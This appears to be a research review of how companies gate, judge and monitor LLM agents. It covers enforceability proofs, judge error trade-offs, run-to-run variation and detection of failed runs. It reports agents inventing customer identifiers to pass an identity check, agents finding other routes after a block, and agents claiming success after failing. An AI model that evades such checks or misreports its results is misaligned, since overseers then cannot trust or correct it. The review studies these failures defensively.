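One direction of the proof shows how to build the gate. The gate tracks whether the run so far is acceptable and refuses exactly those actions that would make it unacceptable. The run therefore always stays acceptable, and the gate never refuses an action in a compliant run.

Conversely, suppose a rule has no definite point of violation. Then some endless run breaks the rule even though, at every step, it could still have gone on to comply. A transparent gate must allow each step, because the steps so far also begin a compliant run. It therefore allows the whole run and fails to enforce the rule. Neither rewriting actions nor deciding at random lets the gate enforce more rules.

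A daily transfer cap meets both conditions. Suppose the limit for a recipient is 10,000, and the agent has already sent 6,000 today and proposes another 5,000. The gate blocks the transfer because it would bring the total to 11,000. The counter stays at 6,000 because no money has moved, so the gate would still allow a later transfer of 4,000, which would bring the total to exactly 10,000. A limit of 10,000 per transfer would have allowed the 5,000.

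Even this simple rule depends on details outside the formula. Ray's version keeps a separate counter for each recipient and day, so an agent could send 10,000 each to ten recipients. A company that wants to limit the total needs another counter. The date has to come from a trusted clock, because an agent that supplied the date could count today's transfer against tomorrow's limit.

Simultaneous payments can also exceed the cap. If two agents each propose 4,000 at the same moment and both checks read a running total of 6,000, both pass and the total becomes 14,000. To prevent this, the gate has to check and update the counter as one indivisible operation. Kaptein and colleagues report that Kyvvu's shared record is only "eventually" consistent across agents and may miss violations when many agents run at once. That may be acceptable for some rules, but not for a cap that must hold exactly.

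Richer rules are also harder to test. If refunds restored part of the allowance, the counter would have to go down as well as up. Ray proves that once rules can use two counters that go down and can be tested for zero, no program can determine for every set of rules whether it would ever block anything. The gate could still apply these rules to each action, but the company would lose a basic automatic test for mistakes in them. The test remains possible for a restricted class of rules whose counters only increase, and the daily cap is in that class.

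By contrast, a gate cannot enforce the payment rule. If the gate allows a payment and no confirmation ever comes, the agent has broken the rule and the money has already been sent. If the gate blocks the payment, it has stopped one that a confirmation might have followed. There is also no later moment at which the rule definitely fails, since the confirmation could still arrive.

A company that cares about confirmations has to change either the rule or the payment system:

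- It can require the confirmation before the payment, which is a safety property. This works if a manager confirms the payment, but not if the recipient has to confirm that the money arrived.
- It can refuse a second payment while the first is unconfirmed, so that at most one is ever outstanding.
- It can use a payment service that holds the money until the confirmation arrives, which restores the ability that edit automata rely on.

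Adding a deadline to a requirement does not let a gate enforce it. "A confirmation must arrive within 24 hours" is a safety property because it has a definite point of violation. But Schneider observed that a mechanism cannot prevent this violation, because it cannot stop time. Basin and colleagues (2012) later refined his theory, and their line of work separates actions that a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe. A mechanism can only observe a missed deadline, so the right tool is a monitor that raises an alarm if no confirmation has arrived after 24 hours.

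### Rules that need a judge

Ray's theorem assumes that the relevant facts are known. Code can read the amount of a transfer from a field in the request, but no field records whether an email "contains personal data". A name and a phone number might belong to a customer or to the company's own press office, and a paragraph with no names might still identify someone.

A gate for such a rule needs a judge, usually a trained classifier or a language model, that scores each proposed action. The gate blocks the action if its score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false blocks.

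Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, to show the limit of this trade-off. For a given body of information about each action, every miss rate has a lowest achievable false-block rate, and no threshold, combination of judges or wrapper that uses the same information can go below it. A judge that also receives the source of each paragraph in an email could outperform one that receives only the text, provided it uses the extra information well.

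Because violations are usually rare, even a low rate of false blocks can mean that most blocked actions are legitimate. One of Ray's example targets is to miss at most 5% of violations and block at most 10% of permitted actions. If 100 of 10,000 emails violate the rule, a gate with exactly those rates stops 95 violations, lets 5 through and blocks 990 permitted emails. About 91% of the emails it blocks are legitimate. If staff have to review them all, they will spend most of their time releasing harmless emails.

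Small miss rates also add up over a run. If an agent proposes 20 violating actions and the gate independently misses each with probability 5%, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Independence is a strong assumption, because a consistent judge will return the same verdict each time an agent resubmits an identical email, while an agent that rewords the email after each refusal may get it through more often than this calculation predicts.

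A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two judges each miss 10% of violations and falsely flag 10% of permitted actions, and their errors are independent, a gate that blocks when either one flags an action misses 1% of violations and falsely blocks 19% of permitted actions. Without independence, Ray's bounds put the miss rate between 0% and 10% and the false-block rate between 10% and 20%, depending on how the errors overlap. Two language models with similar training may well miss many of the same violations, in which case the second adds little.

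Using a language model as a judge is also hard to reconcile with the requirement that policies be deterministic. Kaptein and colleagues treat the call to the judge as another step in the run and record its verdict, which the policy then reads. An auditor can reproduce the gate's decision from the recorded verdict, but the verdict may still be wrong.

Companies can sometimes avoid the judge by using a fact that code can check. For example, they can block any email the agent tries to send after it has queried the customer table. Code can apply this rule without the judge's errors, but the rule also blocks emails that contain no customer data. It makes sense when a leak would be very harmful and the agent rarely needs to send email after such a query.

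### Certificates that may require blocking everything

A company may want a guarantee for its judge, such as "at most 5% of runs will contain a violation that the gate missed". Ray shows how to get one with conformal calibration, a statistical method that sets the threshold using labelled examples. The method assumes that future violations will resemble the labelled ones, but it assumes nothing about how the scores are distributed.

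The company collects n actions it knows are violations and has the judge score them. For a risk target δ and runs of H steps, it allows a miss rate of δ/H per step. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold to the score at position (n + 1) × δ/H, rounded down. If that position is 0, there is no score to use, and the gate blocks every action.

With a target miss rate of 5% and a single step, 18 labelled violations give 19 × 0.05 = 0.95, which rounds down to 0. Nineteen give exactly 1, so the threshold is the lowest score among them. For a run of 20 steps, the allowed miss rate per step is 5% / 20 = 0.25%, so the company needs at least 399 labelled violations before the gate may allow anything. Calibrating on whole labelled runs avoids dividing by 20 but requires future runs as a whole to resemble the labelled ones.

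A gate can satisfy the guarantee by blocking everything, and this happened when Ray tested 23 judges on instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks with planted prompt injections. He had only 35 violations to divide between calibration and testing. With so few examples, all 23 judges ended up with a threshold that blocked everything at the 5% target, so the result does not show that the judges were bad. But a buyer who hears only that a gate is "certified at 5%" can't tell whether it lets any work through.

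The guarantee also fails against attackers, because they can choose violations that do not resemble the labelled ones. If added text can raise the judge's miss rate by up to η at each of H steps, the bound on unsafe runs grows from δ to δ + Hη. With a 5% target, 20 steps and an η of 5 percentage points, the bound is 105%, which guarantees nothing. A company could calibrate more strictly, but it would need to know the largest possible η, and testing a few attacks gives only a lower bound on it. The transfer cap does not have this weakness, because it depends on the sum of the transfers, here 6,000 and 5,000, which added text cannot change.

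### What the agent does after a block

The calculations so far have treated the agent's proposals as fixed, but an agent may try something else after being refused. Logs from unguarded runs are therefore a poor guide to how a gate will perform.

Ray proves the point with two invented systems. In both, the first action is a violation with probability q, the judge gives every action the same score, and no violation follows if the gate allows the first action. Their unguarded logs are therefore statistically identical. The systems differ only after a block, when the first proposes a harmless action and the second proposes a new violation with probability p.

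A company that accepts no risk must block the first action in both systems, because the judge cannot distinguish good actions from bad. In the second system, the company must also block the next action. With q = 0.2 and p = 0.5, it blocks an average of 0.8 permitted actions per run in the first system and 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 in the second. This difference exists only when the gate is on, so no analysis of the unguarded logs could reveal it.

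A common way to introduce a gate, recommended by Kaptein and colleagues, is to first run new policies in a mode that calculates and logs the scores without acting on them. This helps the company find badly written rules and see which actions the gate would have stopped, but it cannot show whether agents would then ask for approval, give up or look for another way to send the data. To find that out, the company has to turn the gate on, preferably in a test environment, and compare runs of the same tasks with and without it.

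Ray ran such a comparison on 389 pairs of a task and a planted attack. A strict gate stopped 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 5 other attacks succeeded only when the gate was on. A more lenient gate stopped 29, but 22 others succeeded only when it was on. Ray takes these new attacks as proof that blocking changes what the agent does next. Some may be due to chance, since two runs of the same 389 pairs without a gate produced 45 and 38 successful attacks. Comparing two runs without a gate, pair by pair, would show how many "new" attacks to expect by chance alone.

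*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents finish their task after a block. Two fairly small open models served as agents in simulated airline and retail customer service. Each agent's proposed actions were checked by the same model acting as a verifier, and after a rejection the agent received the criticism and could try again. Among runs with at least one rejection, at most 21% completed the task, and in the retail setting the share was close to zero. The agents also invented customer identifiers to get past the identity check.

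*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, seems too generous in calling this the most significant empirical finding in the literature on enforcement. Rejections happen more often in runs where the agent is already confused or the task is hard, so some of these runs would have failed even without a gate. After three attempts in the same turn, the verifier also let the last proposal through, which a real gate would not do. The experiment shows that small models often fail to recover from a refusal, but not how much of the failure the refusals caused.

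If blocking affects later proposals, the gate should take that into account. Ray derives a rule for when to block:

λp − w(1 − p) ≥ Γ

Here p is the probability that the action is a violation, λ is the loss from letting a violation through, and w is the loss from blocking a permitted action. Γ is the expected extra loss later in the run if the gate blocks rather than allows. With p = 0.2, λ = 10 and w = 1, the left side is 1.2. If the agent will behave the same afterward either way, Γ is 0 and the gate should block. But if blocking tends to lead the agent to do something worse, and Γ is 2, allowing the action has the lower expected loss. Nobody knows Γ without experiments, and few companies would knowingly let a probable leak through because they feared what the agent would try next.

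Another way to deal with a dangerous next attempt is to end the run, so the agent has no chance to find a workaround in the same run. Schneider's monitors stop the program at the first violation, and a block in Kaptein and colleagues' scheme ends the task. The drawback is that the task fails, sometimes when it is half-finished. For example, the agent may have cancelled an appointment but not replaced it.

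A gate that lets the agent continue should at least keep a record of what it has blocked. In a two-step example that Ray solved exactly, the second proposal always receives the same low score, but it is a violation 60% of the time after the gate has blocked a high-scoring proposal and only 2% of the time after a low-scoring one. With the risk of an unsafe run limited to 5%, a gate that uses this history blocks an average of 0.55 permitted actions per run, compared with 1.14 for a gate with fixed score thresholds. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that a record of earlier refusals can help as much as a better judge.

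A gate can enforce a rule correctly and still let the agent start a task it can't finish. Under the rule against sending after reading, the gate allows the report agent to read the customer table at step 2, then refuses the email to the auditor at step 40. The agent breaks no rule, but it wastes the 37 steps in between. The gate has no reason to refuse the read, because reading is permitted and the gate has no information about the agent's plans.

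*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having the agent write a structured plan, which the system formally checks against the rules before any tool runs. During the run, the gate still checks each action, and if it blocks one, the plan gives the agent a permitted way to continue. The paper reports an average task success rate 1.7 times that of the best alternatives tested, with no violations of the written specifications. For the report agent, such a check could expose the conflict between the customer table and the email before step 1, when the agent can still prepare the auditor's copy from other data or ask for an exception.

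## Repeated-run experiments: how much the same agent varies

A formal check on an agent's plan covers only the run that produced the plan, and the next run may produce a different one. Researchers measure this variation by giving an agent the same task many times and comparing the runs. Their results support only part of the case against existing practices. Agents choose fairly similar steps each time, and some stronger models repeat their successes more reliably, but even leading models complete some business tasks on one attempt and fail them on the next.

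### Ten runs of the same task

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models 19 office tasks, ten times each, for 1,140 runs in total. Some tasks were specific, such as scheduling a design review with Bob at a given time, and others were deliberately vague, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow." The ten simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so differences between runs came from the model. Every run used the common default of 1.0 for temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token.

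Yagubyan's first measure, tool-sequence similarity, compares the ordered lists of tools that two runs called. It counts the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one list into the other, divides by the length of the longer list, and subtracts the result from 1. Suppose one run searches the inbox, looks up a contact and creates a meeting, while another skips the lookup. One insertion makes the lists equal, so the similarity is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. The score for a task is the average over all 45 pairs of its ten runs.

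Argument consistency compares the field values in two runs' calls at each step. It divides the number of values the calls share by the number of distinct values across both. If both runs create a meeting on 4 March at 15:00, but one titles it "Acme call" and the other "Meeting with Dave", they share two of four distinct values and score 0.5. Calls to different tools score 0.

Tool-sequence similarity averaged 0.87 and argument consistency 0.69. Over ten runs of a task, the models averaged between 1.6 and 3.3 different tool sequences, with Llama 3.3 at the high end, so most runs repeated a sequence from an earlier run.

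Variation in arguments did not predict failure (its correlation with correctness was 0.12, which could easily be chance). That makes sense if most differences resemble the one between the two meeting titles, but two runs that agreed on the title and disagreed on the date would also score 0.5. The finding shows that most argument differences in these tasks were harmless under the study's grading. It is not a reason for a company to ignore arguments in general, because the recipient and amount of a payment are also arguments.

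Similarity in tool order across runs did predict success. Combinations of a model and a task with a similarity of at least 0.90 produced correct runs 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% for the rest. Yagubyan therefore proposes low similarity as a warning sign that needs no answer key. However, the link is partly built into the grading, because a run that skips a required tool fails and also lowers the similarity score if other runs call that tool. Hard tasks may also cause both variation and errors. An agent that makes the same mistake in all ten runs still gets a perfect similarity score.

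About 60% of first differences between runs appeared within the first two steps, so Yagubyan suggests comparing only the first two tool calls with a reference run. But easy tasks took 1.9 calls on average and hard ones 3.0, so two steps were most of the run. The result is weak evidence about an agent that first goes wrong at step 40.

Argument consistency was 0.52 for vague tasks and 0.72 for the others, and Yagubyan concludes that clear instructions matter more than the choice of model. But the paper compares the two effects on different statistical scales. When both are converted to the share of variation explained, clarity and model choice each account for roughly 8% of the differences in arguments, and model choice accounts for more of the differences in tool order (15% against about 5%). The study also did not test clearer wordings of the same task. Still, some of the variation that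 critics attribute to agents probably comes from requests that several different actions would satisfy.

### Why a steady average can mislead

The six models in that study date from 2025 or earlier. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on 258 tasks that combine images with tool use. Repeating the whole benchmark three times for two models gave standard deviations in success rate of only 1.21 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for KIMI 2.6. Some of that variation came from the grading model, since grading identical runs three times gave standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79.

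A company that tracked this average would see a stable agent even if half of the agent's tasks could succeed or fail on any given run. Suppose an agent always completes 125 of 500 tasks, never completes another 125, and has a 50% chance of completing each of the remaining 250. Its average is 50%, with a standard deviation of only 1.6 points between runs, because successes and failures on different tasks mostly cancel out.

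Real agents show a similar pattern. In *SWE-agent* (2024), an early coding agent solved an average of 17.94% of its tasks over six runs, with a spread of 0.49 points, but it solved 32.67% in at least one run. Overall scores can also vary between runs. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested agents on finding the root causes of faults and reports scores of 62%, 69% and 76% for three passes of the same agent with the weaker of two models.

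A better measure for this purpose is the probability that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at the same task. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) credits this measure to τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks for agents. If an agent has a 0.9 chance of success on every attempt at every task, and the attempts are independent, its probability of succeeding five times in a row is 0.9^5, or about 0.59. An agent that always completes nine tasks out of ten and always fails the tenth also averages 0.9, but it completes 90% of the tasks five times out of five. With independent attempts, any agent that averages 0.9 scores between 0.59 and 0.9 on this measure.

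In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) applied the measure to 60,000 runs of coding agents. They ran each configuration ten times on 500 tasks and calculated, for each task, the share of possible groups of five runs that contained no failure. An agent that fails once in ten runs scores 0.5 on that task, because 126 of the 252 possible groups leave out the failed run. The average success rates had standard deviations of only 0.7 to 1.8 points. But one agent's success rate fell from 34.4% on a single attempt to 15.5% when all five had to succeed, and a stronger agent's fell from 63.5% to 49.1%.

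The same experiment tested whether a lower temperature solves the problem. At temperature 0, a model should always pick the most likely token, so identical runs should give identical text, but rounding errors and the way servers group requests still produce small differences. Lowering the temperature did not consistently shrink the spread of average scores. For one model, DeepSWE-preview, it typically delayed the first difference between runs from token 5 to token 56, but the model's success rate with one of the two sets of surrounding software fell from 31.4% to 20.4%.

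A small difference can change the result. In two runs at temperature 0, the model wrote the same 93 tokens about a bug in Django, a web framework, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. One run searched a single file and inserted its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched a whole directory and solved the task. The wording probably mattered only because it led to a different tool call, whose result shaped the next step.

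### Business tasks and 2026 models

The most relevant test for companies is *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), which has several co-authors from Microsoft. The researchers gave 18 models 507 tasks in retail, travel, insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm, with 20 attempts per task. A second model played the customer or employee. The researchers reset the simulated records before each attempt and afterward checked whether the agent had made exactly the required changes. For 30 tasks, they also graded the final message.

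| Agent or model | Tasks | One attempt | All attempts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | Coding | 34.4% | 15.5% (5 of 5) | Bjarnason and colleagues |
| Devstral-2 | Coding | 63.5% | 49.1% (5 of 5) | Bjarnason and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 5 | Business | 66.50% | 47.53% (20 of 20) | Li and colleagues |
| Kimi K3 | Business | 57.37% | 17.60% (20 of 20) | Li and colleagues |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Business | 51.70% | 10.93% (20 of 20) | Li and colleagues |

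Claude Opus 5 is only 9 points ahead of Kimi K3 on one attempt but 30 points ahead on all 20. If Opus 5 had the same independent 66.5% chance on every task, it would complete only about 0.03% of tasks 20 times in a row. Instead, it reliably completes nearly half of them and succeeds in roughly 36% of attempts on the rest. Its behaviour is therefore much more repeatable than the word "non-deterministic" suggests, though unreliable on many tasks. (In an airline customer-service experiment, success fell from 29.6% on one attempt to 8.0% on all five.)

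Two agents with the same average success rate can need quite different controls. If each succeeds on 90% of refunds, a company that handles 10,000 should expect 1,000 failures with either agent. If an agent always fails on the same kinds of refund, repeated tests can identify them, and the company can give those refunds to staff. If it fails at random, tests can measure how often it fails but cannot predict which refund will fail next, so the company has to check each refund before payment or find the errors afterward. Random failure is the strongest argument for enforcement from these experiments, but it applies only where a check can recognise the error.

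Better models may vary less between runs. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, replacing the weaker model, Luna, with the stronger one, Sol, raised the share of cases solved at least once in three passes by only 2 to 7 points, but the share solved in some passes and not others fell from 32–36% to 7–8%. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) argues that capability gains do not automatically make agents more reliable. Both claims can be true because a stronger model may be more consistent in one comparison but not in another, so companies have to measure consistency on their own tasks.

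Current models still vary between runs on difficult tasks. *ChiProgramBench* (2026) asked agents to reconstruct electronic circuits, with two runs per task. GPT-6 Astra passed both runs on 5 of 18 tasks, and on 7 when given guidance about the circuit's function. Claude Opus 5.5 passed both on 6 tasks with or without guidance, though guidance narrowed the average gap between its two scores from 16.0 to 7.1 points. The gap widened for two other models, so guidance does not always make an agent more consistent. With only 18 tasks, these differences are very uncertain.

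Agents seem to become less reliable as tasks get longer. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that across 23,392 runs, reliability fell more than proportionally as task complexity increased, with complexity depending on both length and subject area. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of work in business software, found the most variation on tasks that span several applications, where an early difference can affect more later decisions. Two of the models tested had the same best score of 0.80, but one could not reproduce it reliably.

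These experiments probably understate some of the variation that companies will see. A simulator can restore the same customer records before each attempt, whereas real records change between runs and outside services time out. The benchmarks can measure how reliably an agent completes a task, but they count a misfiled ticket and a payment to the wrong person as one failure each, so they don't measure how much damage those failures would cause. They also don't measure how often the harder tasks occur in a real company.

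### Keeping variation out of the business outcome

A company that wants repeatable results could try to make the agent's steps repeatable. Dhage (2026) tested this in *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems*, using two fairly small open models on two tasks: calculating expected losses on 12 loans and classifying ten contract clauses. Each model ran each task 100 times per setup. Without constraints, between 42% and 91% of runs matched the most common run exactly.

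Dhage then fixed the order of the steps, allowed one tool per step, and checked each tool's output. Exact repetition improved in one of the four combinations, worsened in two, and did not change significantly in the other. This was because the measure also compared the agents' written plans, and counted "load_document" and "Load Document" as different. The tools, steps and outputs were already almost identical whenever a run succeeded, so an agent described as "42% reproducible" could have done the same work nearly every time.

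When Dhage also required a plan in a fixed format and checked it before any tool ran, exact repetition rose to between 98% and 100%. (The abstract gives 100% for all four combinations, but the results show 98% in one.) Much of this gain follows from the design, because the log now kept only the checked plan and not the model's own wording. Success rates had been at least 97% from the start. For one model, runs took 41% to 47% longer than without constraints. The approach suits tasks whose steps a company can list in advance, but for such tasks an ordinary program that calls a model only where needed may be simpler.

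*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) proposes controlling the result and letting the steps vary. Before a run, the company decides which properties of the result matter to the rest of the process and which conditions they must meet. The agent can then take any steps, but its result takes effect only after passing a check that the agent cannot change. Two results with the same relevant properties count as equivalent, even if the runs differed. For the two meetings with different titles, a company would probably list the date, time and attendees as relevant, but not the title.

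Their example is a coding agent that must make a payment service reject invalid IBANs (international bank account numbers). One run writes the validation directly and passes. Another uses a library the company has not approved, so the check rejects its result even though the code may work. A third run also passes because its code has the same relevant properties as the first run's, though it is structured differently.

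The check covers only the properties someone thought to include. If the requirement doesn't mention lowercase IBANs, one accepted version may allow them while another rejects them. Mandl and colleagues have not tested the proposal or offered a general method for choosing the properties. But the approach gives a clearer target than identical runs, which a company rarely needs.

It works only if the check comes before any irreversible effect, which is where Mandl and colleagues place it. When an irreversible effect is also hard to check, they recommend human approval or not using a language model for that step.

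## Detection experiments: whether monitors notice failed runs

When a company cannot check a result before it takes effect, it has to rely on noticing the failure afterwards. Researchers test whether monitors can do this by giving them runs whose outcomes the researchers already know. In these tests, agents often report success after failing, so ordinary success signals miss many failures. Monitors built for agents catch some of these failures, and in a few tests nearly all of them, so the claim that monitoring fails is too strong. But many alarms are false, and an alarm raised during a run may still come after the damage.

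### Agents that report success after failing

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied "false success", where an agent claims to have completed a task but the final state of the system contradicts it. For example, an airline agent tells a customer that a $686 refund is on its way, but the database contains no refund.

The main data were 9,876 runs by eight model families on tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Runs are scored by comparing the final state of the environment with the state the task requires, regardless of what the agent says. 1,730 runs failed. Advani sorted these failures by the agent's closing message, using text patterns such as "has been processed" or "I cannot". The agent claimed success in 616 of them and admitted failure or handed the customer over in 753. The other 361 were ambiguous.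 A manual check of 200 runs agreed with the pattern-based classification in 91.5% of cases.

False successes made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in retail, but 3% in telecom. The simulated customer in telecom can check the state independently, which may suppress false claims. However, this is one domain with 15 cases, and it differs from the others in other ways too. The share also varied by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In its written reasoning, Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to infer that the action must have worked instead of checking.

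A second dataset came from AppWorld, a benchmark of personal tasks such as email, payments and shopping. Its agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, so their reports can be labeled without matching text patterns. Of 1,879 failed runs, 1,425 (75.8%) had reported success. These figures exclude runs that ended without a report and agents that report success every time they finish. The models are old, with GPT-4o among the newest.

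All these percentages are shares of failures. False successes made up about 6% of all tau2-bench runs, and a dashboard based on the agent's own reports would have counted every one as a success.

Checking the final state is better, but it misses agents that reach the right result in a forbidden way, such as skipping a required policy check. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) rescored customer-service runs to require correct procedure as well as the correct result. GPT-5's success rate in retail fell from 79% to 58%, and a Mistral model's fell from 68% to 16%.

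### Judges that read the transcript

A common way to monitor agents is to have a second language model judge whether the agent completed the task. Advani scored such judges by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real success, with ties counting half. A monitor that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

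Advani tested five judge models with five prompts each. The best result, 0.640, came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's closing message removed. Giving the judge the full task specification, including the expected actions, produced 0.632.

Advani's explanation is that judges take confident language as evidence of success. Judges rated runs with such language as more complete, regardless of the outcome. This can't be the whole explanation, because the best judge still scored only 0.640 without the closing message. Most prompts also allowed only a verdict and a confidence value, which left ordinary models no room to work through the steps. That isn't a full explanation either, since two reasoning models did no better.

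On AppWorld, the best judge scored 0.54, but this is weak evidence of whether judges notice failures. All 200 runs had failed, so "not completed" was the right answer every time. The score only measures whether judges found runs that falsely claimed success more suspicious than runs that admitted failure, and they had no reason to.

How well a judge detects failed runs depends heavily on what it reads. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulated a support desk with 100 correct runs and 300 copies, each with one planted fault. One fault was a refund of the right amount issued without the required eligibility check, which leaves the agent's reply to the customer unchanged. A judge that received only the request and the reply could not distinguish these runs from the correct ones, and it flagged 33% of the correct runs. When the same model received every step and an instruction to check each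 one, it flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 correct runs.

This setting makes detection easier because the runs are short and scripted and can be checked against a written procedure. Even so, the step-by-step judge caught only 18% of runs in which the agent added an invented promise to its reply. A smaller model with the same instructions caught 99% of the faults but also flagged every correct run, so it was useless as a monitor.

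Some evidence is not in the transcript at all. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) argues that a judge often has to query files, databases or the running application before it can decide. Two experiments with agents that operate computer programs support this:

- In *OpenComputer* (2026), a coded check of the application's state agreed with human reviewers on 113 of 120 tasks, compared with 95 for a language-model judge.
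- In *VeriCUA* (2026), a verifier that inspected the live application accepted 13.9% of failed runs on a set of desktop tasks, compared with 27.9% for a judge that read the screens. The verifier left 22% of runs undecided.

Newer judges may also be better. *SkillForgeBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, running inside OpenAI's coding agent Codex, closely matched human scores on 50 tasks. This does not show that GPT-5.5 would catch false successes, but Advani's ceiling of 0.65 applies to judges from 2025 or earlier and may not be permanent.

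### Classifiers trained on known failures

Advani also trained simple text classifiers, which count words and word pairs in a transcript and learn which ones distinguish false successes from real ones. They reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tau2-bench tasks that did not appear in training. One classifier took about a millisecond per run, while a judge took about four seconds.

The paper claims a much larger practical advantage for the classifier. When each method flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, the classifier found 72% of false successes and the best judge found 13%. These figures are not comparable because false successes made up very different shares of the two sets of test runs. Half of the classifier's flags were correct, which implies a share of about 7% (50% × 10% / 72%). For the judge, 58% of flags were correct, which implies a share of about 45%. With that share, even a perfect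 judge that flagged 10% of runs would find only 22% of the false successes. The AUROC scores are a better guide because they don't depend on this share, and they also favour the classifier.

The AppWorld classifiers scored up to 0.95 using only the sequence of calls the agent made, but the data again contained only failed runs. The classifiers learned to distinguish agents that wrongly reported success from agents that reported failure, a difference the company could already see in the status field. This result is therefore no evidence that a classifier can find the failures among runs that all report success.

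Classifiers also transfer poorly to new domains. They scored between 0.66 and 0.70 when trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised the simplest classifier's score to between 0.79 and 0.83 but made a more complex classifier worse. Classifiers transferred much better to a new model on familiar tasks, with average scores around 0.9.

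To find 50 examples of false success, staff would have to check about 800 runs at the tau2-bench rate of 6%, or about 5,000 if only 1% of runs fail silently.

### Alarms during the run

The monitors discussed so far read finished runs. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, tested monitors that update after every step, using 2,823 runs from 25 datasets. These monitors use a numerical representation of the step's text, the model's uncertainty about its tokens, and details of the action, such as the tool, delay, output length and whether an error occurred. The uncertainty signal added almost nothing, so companies lose little if their model provider withholds it.

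The main monitor learns only from healthy runs. It predicts the next step, measures how surprising the actual step is, and keeps a running total:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − κ)

Here z_t is the surprise at step t and κ is an allowance for normal variation. Suppose κ is 0.5 and every step after a fault has a surprise of 1.5. The total then rises by 1 per step, and an alarm set to go off above 4 goes off on the fifth step. The running total can detect small problems that persist, but detecting them takes time.

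In Dubey's example traces, alarms came one step after the planted fault. On AFTraj-2K, a dataset from another project, the monitor caught 51% of failures that lasted at least nine steps and none that ended within three. Because 61% of failures ended within three steps, it caught only 4.8% of all failures with false alarms capped at 5%. Its AUROC on the same data was 0.745, so it ranked runs fairly well despite catching few failures at that limit.

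What the monitor catches also depends on the kind of failure. Its detection rates varied widely across nine datasets from real agents:

| Planted failure | Share caught, by dataset |
|---|---|
| Agent repeats itself in a loop | 48–100% |
| Tool errors pile up | 17–100% |
| Agent drifts to another goal | 66–86% in four of five datasets |
| Tool returns garbled data | 5–50% |
| Tool returns the wrong document | 0–20% |

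The last two failures change the data but have little effect on the agent's behaviour. Extra features, such as how well a tool's result matches the query, raised detection of corrupted content from under 30% to almost 60%. A plausible but wrong number still can't be detected without an outside source to compare it with.

Dubey also examined 30 runs without planted faults, 11 of which failed. In seven, the agent stopped before finishing, and the monitor cannot detect these silent aborts. A five-line program that checked whether the last step was empty or a bare tool call caught all seven, with no false alarms. The monitor caught one of three runs with invented figures.

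Like the text classifiers, these monitors need fresh data for each deployment. When Dubey calibrated a monitor on one model's runs and applied it to another's, its AUROC was 0.527 and it raised alarms on 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating it on the new model raised the AUROC to 0.885.

Ordinary code did better than the monitor where the task allowed it. One check recalculated the agent's stated total from the tool results, and another confirmed that the agent had made every required call. Together they caught 96% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the monitor caught 54% and flagged 11 of the 63. On 120 later runs, the checks caught 93% of failures, again with no false alarms. They work because these tasks have a total to recalculate and a known list of required calls. Open-ended tasks, such as settling a complaint, have neither.

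*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained a monitor on earlier runs labelled only as successes or failures. With a nominal false-alarm rate of 10%, the monitor caught between 56% and 93% of failed runs, depending on the benchmark. Some older methods caught most failures on three of the four benchmarks, but only just before the run ended. In one 20-step example, PrefixGuard raised its first alarm at step 13.

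### Finding the step that went wrong

After an alarm, someone has to find the cause. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) compared methods for finding it with a rule that always names the last step as the cause, without reading anything. On three sets of customer-service failures, the rule was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time, more often than any method they tested.

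This happens because of how the benchmark labels failures. In a related set of 596 failures, only 66 (11%) contained an action that made the goal unreachable. In the rest, the agent gave up while the task was still possible, and the benchmark labels the step where it gave up, usually the last one. On 38 failures with a verified harmful action, the best fixed-position rule was right 44% of the time. A random guess is right about as often because these runs are short.

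High accuracy at finding the failed step may therefore reflect only where in a run the labeled failures tend to occur. But on Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs by groups of agents, six of ten published results beat the best rule that always names the same position. The strongest found the right step in 52% of one set of runs, compared with 16% for always naming the first step.

A monitor for failed runs should be compared with a simple step count. In Naagarajan and Streif's data, step count alone identified failed runs with an AUROC of 0.72. The best single signal, the model's internal activations, reached 0.79, but companies that rent a model usually cannot read its activations.

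### When failures are rare

Failures are common in benchmarks, but a company would not keep an agent that failed silently in half its runs. Suppose its agents complete 10,000 runs and 1% fail silently. A detector that finds 80% of failures (80% recall) flags 80 of the 100. If it also flags 5% of the 9,900 good runs, it raises 495 false alarms. Staff then receive 575 alarms, of which 80 (14%) are real, and the detector misses 20 failures.

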